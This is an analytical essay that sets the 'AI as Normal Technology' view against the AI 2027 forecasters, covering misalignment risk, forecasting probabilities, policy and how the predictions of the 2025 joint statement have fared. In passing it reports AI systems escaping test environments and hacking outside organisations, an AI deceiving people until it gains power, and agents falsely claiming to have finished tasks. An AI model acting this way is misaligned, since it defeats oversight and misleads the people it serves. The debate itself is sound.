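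Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI with the wrong goals does enormous damage, by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that no organisation would give so much power to a system that took its orders so literally. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. A cleverer AI might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

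The AI Futures Project responds by citing Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. It says it would not have expected a company to tell a chatbot to avoid political correctness and then release it without checking how literally the chatbot would follow that instruction. The episode shows that companies can skip the early tests Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps to a catastrophe, because Grok had little power to misuse.

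The team also takes the essay to suggest that policymakers shouldn't focus on speculative risks. This goes too far, since the essay makes reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy and recommends joint projects between researchers who disagree. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues listed the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need evidence. But "AI as Normal Technology" calls for extra research money to go to questions that matter more if AI is normal technology. According to the AI Futures Project, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. If research on misalignment could show that the risk is zero, that seems a good reason to fund more of it.

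### The case against AI risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately against the use of probabilities, most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. For human extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any information about whether people could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that the difference from car insurance is "a matter of degree, not kind", because choosing a reference class always takes judgement.

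In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried a range of reference classes and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls this a "non-speculative case for concern". Even the lowest probability would be alarming, but the highest is almost 1,700 times larger, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class.

The alternative is to estimate the probability from a precise model, as in poker. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, though nobody has seen one, because they have data on thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. titotal, who objected to the modelling in AI 2027 on related grounds, makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend in deaths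 from today's AI would be weak evidence about the future systems that people are worried about.

That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
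|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record on other questions would help, partly because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that forecaster's average Brier score is worse by:

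0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck affects scores far more than this bias does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to show reliably which forecaster was better, and they call the bias undetectable in practice. However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tournament limited to such events could detect the bias with about 1,000 questions. It still couldn't show that someone good at judging floods and coups is also good at judging AI.

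"AI as Normal Technology" objects to basing public policy on probability estimates of speculative risks. It does not object to such estimates as academic work or as a help to private decisions, and it accepts that better evidence could one day justify them.

### Nuclear war and social trust

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI catastrophe. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The team adds that someone with complete foreknowledge would give either catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%.

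A defender could reply that disagreement is beside the point. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether the true risk might be zero, and nobody thinks that about nuclear war, since the weapons exist and one country has used them. Nor did they claim, as the team suggests, that nuclear war has a simple objective probability. Their two arguments in fact sort the examples differently:

| Risk | Could the true risk be zero? | Basis for a probability |
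|---|---|---|
| Asteroid YR4 | Yes, and measurements could show it | A precise physical model |
| Nuclear war | No | One nuclear conflict in 80 years |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Yes, and research might show it | No model or close precedent |
| AI eroding social trust | Yes, because AI might improve trust | No model, only loose precedents |

An impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk with a well-founded probability. Calling a risk speculative is therefore no reason to reject a probability for it, and the case against AI risk probabilities has to rest mostly on the lack of a reference class or model for estimating them.

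Nuclear war does only somewhat better on that test. One conflict in 80 years suggests a yearly risk of 1/80, which over 25 years gives 1 − (79/80)^25, or 27%. That is well inside the range on Metaculus. The AI Futures Project points out that no sensible forecaster would stop there, because the base rate would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced on television that he was starting a nuclear war. But the base rate gives forecasters a common starting point, which they lack for AI. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of 48, compared with 2.5 for nuclear war on Metaculus. Some of that gap arises because extinction is much rarer than nuclear war, and estimates of rare events tend to differ by larger factors.

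The team makes a stronger argument when it says that both risks mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan is a fact that someone could discover now. And even if research proved that a misaligned AI could take over, whether one did would still depend on events. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a takeover is possible, and a 30% chance that it happens if it is possible. The overall risk is then 6%. Research could change this estimate to zero or to 30%, but a government that has to decide before the research is finished can't treat the risk as zero.

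"AI as Normal Technology" also warns that AI could erode social trust, increase inequality and entrench discrimination. The AI 2027 team agrees that harm to social trust is extremely plausible, but points out that nobody has a precise model of it and that AI might improve trust instead. By the essay's own tests, this risk looks speculative and has no meaningful probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these harms have precedents. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and inequality, and people and companies already use technology to advance their own interests. They also give no probability for the loss of social trust, so they aren't breaking their own rule about numbers. But if they take these risks seriously because of loose precedents, they can't dismiss another risk just because its precedents are loose. They admit in their guide that AI's social effects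 in three to five years are "anyone's guess". The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, notes that as computer scientists they have few specific arguments about those effects, and he doubts that the social sciences are ready to supply them.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop an AI model restricts freedom, but paying for better defences against AI does not. In the 2024 essay they conclude that the burden of evidence falls on people who want restrictions, who must justify their risk estimates and address the possibility that these are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why estimates might be too low, because nobody is using low estimates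 to argue for restrictions.

The AI Futures Project asks whether the essay's own concern about discrimination meets this standard. A defender could reply that the law can hold an employer responsible for harming particular people with a biased hiring tool, whereas a licensing rule restricts developers who may have harmed nobody. This reply covers discrimination that has already happened, but rules that restrict developers to prevent future discrimination would need the same strong justification as other precautions.

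Kapoor and Narayanan made this idea more precise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it:

- restricts activity because of expected harms instead of demonstrated ones;
- restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm;
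- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers.

On this scale, voluntary tests before a model's release rank low, and export controls on chips are modest. Bans on releasing model weights would need a much stronger case. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified.

This partly answers the AI Futures Project's most serious charge, that *AI as Normal Technology* treats great uncertainty as proof of safety. The team compares its reasoning to that of some commentators on COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen was unsure who was right. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess, because it could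 be too late once they were certain. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, likewise argues that policymakers should address AI risks now even though nobody can quantify them precisely.

The AI 2027 forecasters ask whether COVID-19 is too favourable an example, and mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. They reply that they only want people to use the best available tools for making decisions under uncertainty. That is a fair defence of the narrow claim, since ignorance isn't evidence of safety, however many scares turn out to be false. But deciding how much to spend on responding to a warning requires knowing how often similar warnings have been right, and one success can't show that. The evidence for COVID-19 was also of a different kind, because in March 2020 people could count infections and watch the number grow. The forecasters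 expect the reply that earlier pandemics made COVID-19 non-speculative, and answer that many people at the time still insisted there was "no evidence" it would become a pandemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply, which is that restricting AI may not be the cautious choice. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L, and that a restriction removes a share r of the risk at a cost of C. The restriction is worthwhile if:

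p × r × L > C

The COVID-19 argument is about p, but Narayanan and Kapoor also question r. They think limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would leave society depending on a single barrier, which could fail as soon as someone found a cheaper way to train models. If the restriction made a catastrophe more likely overall, r would be negative, and a higher p would make the restriction more harmful.

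Uncertainty about r also weakens their own recommendations. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how they could be sure that restrictions would probably increase the risk if they thought the risk was so hard to estimate. The reader also wanted policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. "AI as Normal Technology" accepts a similar standard, that policies should do no harm if their main assumptions are wrong. Most of its proposals meet this standard, including whistleblower protections and early warning systems. But it also tells policymakers to "cautiously pursue" open releases of models, while admitting that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Policymakers are supposed to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Anyone who recommends open releases must therefore believe that the chance of losing control is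 low enough to accept, even if they never state a number.

### The dispute over dates

The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. "AI as Normal Technology" declines to predict what lies beyond the world it describes, and compares the task to predicting electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could usefully have done. Industrialisation and electrification were 50 to 100 years apart, so the AI Futures Project guessed that Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar timescale in mind for AI. It stressed that they had never given this estimate, and wondered whether they would accept 25 years or 200.

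In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject detailed scenarios as part of the other side's worldview, and argue that people and institutions could still bring about radically different futures, including one like AI 2027. They also think forecasts do little good until researchers get better at measuring the present, since people may be unable to tell whether someone has built AGI even afterward.

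Narayanan and Kapoor object to ungrounded probabilities on principle. They did so before AI 2027 came out, so they didn't invent the objection to avoid its authors' questions. They also accept forecasts of definite milestones. In the 2024 essay they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match people on certain graduate exam questions before 2040, though they thought it meant little for policy. The philosopher Seth Lazar draws a similar boundary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, where he defends thinking ahead within a "technological horizon", roughly the futures that people can reliably project from present technology and institutions.

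But someone who rejects probabilities can still use scenarios. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, so it recommends working through hypothetical disasters systematically.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a probability claim when they say they are describing the median outcome. If AI's effects take decades in the median case, there is about a 50% chance that they arrive sooner. The same median is compatible with either a 1% or a 30% chance of transformation within ten years, and a government would need to prepare very differently for each. If the economy changed completely by 2032, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they had only described the middle of the range. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their 2024 essay by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters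 accountable because others can track who is right.

Their refusal to give scenarios doesn't mean that they make no forecasts. They have made several predictions that could fail:

| Prediction | Date | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The world in 2027 will look much like 2025 | 2027 | How much change would count against it |
| AI's economic effects will take decades | Loose | How many decades, and how likely this is |
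| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting | None | What "meaningfully" requires |
| People will outperform the best AIs in many jobs | At least 50 years | How many jobs |

The last forecast comes from the joint statement of November 2025, in which Kapoor and colleagues also say that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would count as a failure of the normal technology view. These are forecasts in the ordinary sense, because events could prove them wrong. But none has a probability, so nobody can score Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence. Their restraint therefore seems sincere, but it also protects their broader thesis from tests that AI 2027 faces because it gives dates and percentages.

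In the May 2026 essay, they argue that people who favour extraordinary interventions should state exactly which restrictions they would support, and that without such limits the demands will probably keep growing. The AI 2027 forecasters could likewise object that "decades" is imprecise.

### Why some charges got no direct answer

Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI Futures Project talked past them because the two sides hold different worldviews. In their view, each worldview has its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, which reinforce one another, so a sentence written in one can make its author look clueless when read in the other. They expected that a point-by-point response would only talk past Alexander in turn. They offered moderated conversations instead, because participants can ask basic questions in private and edit the result before publishing it. They had already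 had eight to ten of these with various people in the past year.

The guide addresses several of the team's other points but doesn't directly answer the charges about nuclear war, social trust, discrimination or COVID-19. The May 2026 essay partly overlaps with the COVID-19 argument, but it responds to Thompson and doesn't mention the AI 2027 authors.

The difference in worldviews is a reasonable explanation for some of the confusion. The AI Futures Project did attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor a view about nuclear war that they hadn't expressed. But the difference is a poor reason for leaving the double-standard charges unanswered, because those charges start from the essay's own definitions. A reader can ask why the lack of a model counts against one risk and not another without believing in superintelligence.

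The appeal to worldviews is also in tension with the definition of a speculative risk. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that research will clarify whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, but also that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between the two camps. Both predictions could be true if the evidence became clear and people still refused to accept it. In that case, policymakers who waited for the experts to agree would wait too long.

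## The joint statement of November 2025 and how its predictions have fared

In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one from each team, attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was also there, then drafted a joint statement based on conversations with people from both teams. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views, and Asterisk magazine published it on its blog that November.

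Kapoor and colleagues make eleven points, five of them predictions and six about policy. On policy, they agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AIs to behave as people intend, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AIs control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. The two teams still disagree about whether safeguards other than alignment would be enough for far more capable systems.

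The signatories also expected AIs to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. In an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo for Lawfare, Kevin Frazier mentioned that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments the previous month and hacked outside organisations.

### The bargain over strong AGI

The most important agreement concerns strong AGI, which the signatories describe as "humans in the cloud". Such an AI could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

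Kapoor and Narayanan committed themselves by naming an event that would prove them wrong, though they consider it very unlikely. They think whether an AI counts as AGI depends partly on its environment, so they don't expect a laboratory to produce strong AGI by training ever larger language models. In their view, developers would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived by a slower route.

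The AI 2027 forecasters' concession is harder to reconcile with what they had written before. The joint statement predicts that AI research will accelerate before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", because automating one part of the work leaves people waiting for another. But in AI 2027, AI makes algorithmic research about 50 times faster three months before superintelligence arrives. In a footnote to the joint statement, the forecasters give their "more nuanced view" that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. They thereby withdraw much of the concession, since most of the dramatic changes in AI 2027 happen in the months before AI can do everything.

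Neither side conceded much, and the disagreement moved to whether anyone can build strong AGI soon. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. Someone's answer to that almost automatically determines whether they expect any jobs to be left for people. theahura sees no reason why any human task should stay out of AI's reach, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train an AI on the recordings.

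This describes well what the joint definition did to the debate, but it leaves out the word "deployed". Suppose a company built an AI that could do everything a doctor does, but the law kept hospitals from using it. Under the joint statement, that would not refute Kapoor and Narayanan, who have always said that the limits on AI's effects are mostly outside the laboratory. So the two teams could still disagree about how quickly the world would change after someone built strong AGI.

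### How firm the predictions were

The signatories expressed very different degrees of confidence:

| Prediction | Period | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI system outscores the best people on all the main benchmarks of 2025 | By 2027 or 2028 | Possible |
| AIs can't reliably do simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Would not surprise any of them much |
| Strong AGI has not arrived | Before 2029 | Probable |
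| The world looks basically as it did in 2025, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Probable |
| AIs can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Part of the same forecast |
| AI speeds up research, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Stated without qualification |
| AIs can't work autonomously for long periods | Until strong AGI | Stated without qualification |

A forecast that saturation was "possible" would not have been wrong even if AIs had made no progress on benchmarks by 2028. The firmer predictions near the bottom of the table are more informative, and they are also the ones now in doubt.

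### Benchmarks and simple tasks

The signatories counted a benchmark as saturated once AIs matched or beat expert humans across its tasks. Their examples included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult exam questions; SWE-Bench, in which AIs fix problems in real software; and the ARC-AGI puzzles. By December 2026, AIs had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. One example is METR's software tasks, which include two of the benchmarks named in the statement. Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said the best models were close to saturating METR's tasks, and it has since introduced harder ones. The saturation prediction is on track, though that doesn't mean one system will beat the best people on every benchmark listed.

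Benchmark saturation would resolve little of the disagreement between the two teams. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benchmarks are poor measures of the skills they are meant to test, so an AI could be superhuman at SWE-Bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The AI 2027 forecasters also see a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but they think it is smaller.

The flight example is about worst cases. A human travel agent might book a flight at an inconvenient time, but wouldn't book one to London for a customer who asked for Paris. The signatories thought AIs in 2029 might still occasionally fail this badly, for instance by getting lost on a website, booking nothing and then claiming to have finished.

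Time horizons suggest why such failures could last. METR's formula for converting a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon can be extended to a success rate of 99%:

99% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/99)^(1/β)

β describes how steeply an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If β is 1, their 99% horizon is about 16 minutes, and if β is 0.6, it is about 46 seconds. Booking a flight can easily take a person longer than that. This calculation is rough because it extends METR's curve well beyond the success rates it was designed to measure, and because software tasks differ from using travel websites. But it shows that an AI can complete some tasks that take a person days and still be unreliable at errands.

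The AI 2027 team thinks developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer.

The prediction about jobs also looks safe so far, since American workers used generative AI in only about 6% of their work hours in spring 2026. But the deadline is more than two years away, and the AI 2027 forecasters expect most of the change to come late.

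### Faster research before strong AGI

The joint statement predicted that research would not accelerate dramatically. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which counts against that prediction. The signatories never defined "dramatically", but Anthropic had set its own threshold, and Ajeya Cotra concluded that the company had crossed it. By that threshold, both teams were wrong within a year.

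In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) gives a reason for caution besides the redacted evidence, which is that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares to the public. That doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

The prediction about autonomy has also fared badly, at least for software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents ran research projects for days and fixed their own broken machines. The signatories could reply that by a "long period" they meant months, but they didn't specify this.

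Working for a long time is different from doing good research, and AIs are still much weaker at the latter. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 leading models for the company Scale AI on 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers had contributed. Each task comes with a working baseline, and the score measures how much of the distance from there to a perfect result the AI covers:

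Score = (AI's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the AI reaches 74%, its score is 63/89, or 71%. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pretraining. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. The best possible result may be something like zero error, which no human researcher could achieve either, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that an AI is 30% as good as a person.

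A reader of the joint statement had asked the AI 2027 team whether AI would still be a normal technology in a similar situation, where AIs did 60% to 70% of the work of AI research, including the programming and experiments, while people still supplied the creative ideas. Under the bargain it would, because such an AI is not strong AGI. But research might by then be moving much faster than either team had predicted for a normal technology.

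### Mathematics and new science

Mathematics has provided the hardest test of the claim that AIs would be unable to discover new science independently. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about points in a plane. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, the number would eventually stay below:

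n^(1 + ε)

He expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. The Xena Project (2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the Millennium Problems, which top forecasters had thought AI very unlikely to solve in 2026.

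The October manuscripts are the best evidence about independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, wrote that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, usually without anyone guiding it through the proof, though people still chose the problems and decided to publish the results. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a question is in a similar position. Most people would say that the student had discovered the answer independently, but would want to see more before calling them an independent researcher. The Riemann hypothesis shows how hard the problems within AI's reach have become, but it is weaker evidence about independence because people may also have contributed a lot to a proof produced with AI.

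Whether the prediction has failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science. Mathematicians make discoveries, and universities usually group them with scientists. If their work counts, the prediction failed more than two years early, because AIs won't lose this ability by 2029. But "new science" may suggest something more like a new drug or a law of nature, which researchers have to test against the world. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so the results don't weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that experiments on people and organisations limit how fast AI can gain knowledge.

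The distinction also fits the failures in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would be convincing, and reviewers rejected both papers. In mathematics, somebody else had usually stated the problem precisely, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. If the prediction did fail, both teams were wrong, because the AI 2027 forecasters had signed it too, although their scenario has AIs doing original research in 2027.

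### How each side restated its position in 2026

In June 2026 Kapoor and Kokotajlo debated in San Francisco at a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork (2026). Kapoor still expected AI to diffuse through society like a normal technology, and Kokotajlo still thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent.

Lifland's interview with Filan came out in August, but they had recorded it before the team brought its forecasts forward in April. He sounded less certain than the AI 2027 scenario. His median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. He thought the title "AI 2027" had made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. The team had published its scenario partly to encourage readers to write alternatives, and he was disappointed that so few had written good ones.

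The team then grew more confident. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already moved their medians earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents were improving faster than they expected. METR's November report had a much larger effect.

On 10 November 2026 both sides published new accounts of their views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be very close to strong AGI. A year earlier, the AI 2027 signatories had agreed, though "only barely", that strong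 AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029. At least some of the team have now abandoned that prediction.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which they say is five months ahead of AI 2027. The original timelines model suggests a smaller lead, if any. By its formula, a pace of 1.7 means an R&D progress multiplier of 2.4, which is between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027. That would put actual progress roughly on schedule.

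The new forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate being right. The team's August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. One of the new methods keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and their median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but those simulations come from the extreme end of the old forecast. Such an unlikely result could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. The team says it reached no firm conclusion about where its model had gone wrong. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which offers some support, though most of them also use figures from Anthropic.

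In their announcement of the research organisation STABL, Kapoor and colleagues placed themselves on a chart with two axes. One measures how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. They criticise "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, which they see as the neglected position.

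The emphasis has changed since "AI as Normal Technology", though none of this contradicts the paper. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated recursive self-improvement as a minor issue, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. They want early warning of its effects, although they still doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

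Kapoor and his co-authors have also become more interested in removing obstacles. For example, if clinical trials prevent AI from delivering new medicines quickly, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. The AI 2027 forecasters expect superintelligent AIs to speed up such steps, while Kapoor and his co-authors want people to reform them.

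The teams have moved further apart on policy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's new scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The scenario includes a modest transparency law of the kind the joint statement supports. Kokotajlo thinks such reforms are good but wouldn't seriously change the situation, because the race would continue. By November, Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. STABL's founders prefer to make society more resilient, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

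Kokotajlo's dates also remain controversial among people who take rapid progress seriously. In late November he spoke with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AIs would be more capable than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil doubts that AIs could keep making rapid progress through better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and little new data. They still agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

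### The promised indicators

At the end of the joint statement, the signatories wrote that they were working together on metrics to show which of the two futures was coming, and told readers to "stay tuned". It is unclear whether they finished these metrics. In their arguments of November 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters used METR's report, Anthropic's figures and surveys of how much AI helps its staff, while Kapoor and colleagues used CRUX, a project that gives AIs long, open-ended tasks, including the research papers that reviewers rejected. They present CRUX as part of STABL's work and not as the shared metrics.

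*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* credits the Golden Gate Institute for AI with an earlier effort to find indicators that both sides would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system. It would report when agents became capable enough to transform a particular field, though they thought that this capability would not always be enough to bring about the transformation.

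An indicator is useful only if the two teams expect different results on it before strong AGI arrives. High benchmark scores and an ordinary-looking economy don't qualify, because both teams predicted them. A reader of the joint statement suggested a better indicator, whether an AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI will need a long feedback loop with the real world, and an AI that learned new jobs from a handful of examples would need much less of that feedback. Kokotajlo told Patel he expects AI's inefficient use of data to disappear relatively quickly once AIs have fully automated AI research.
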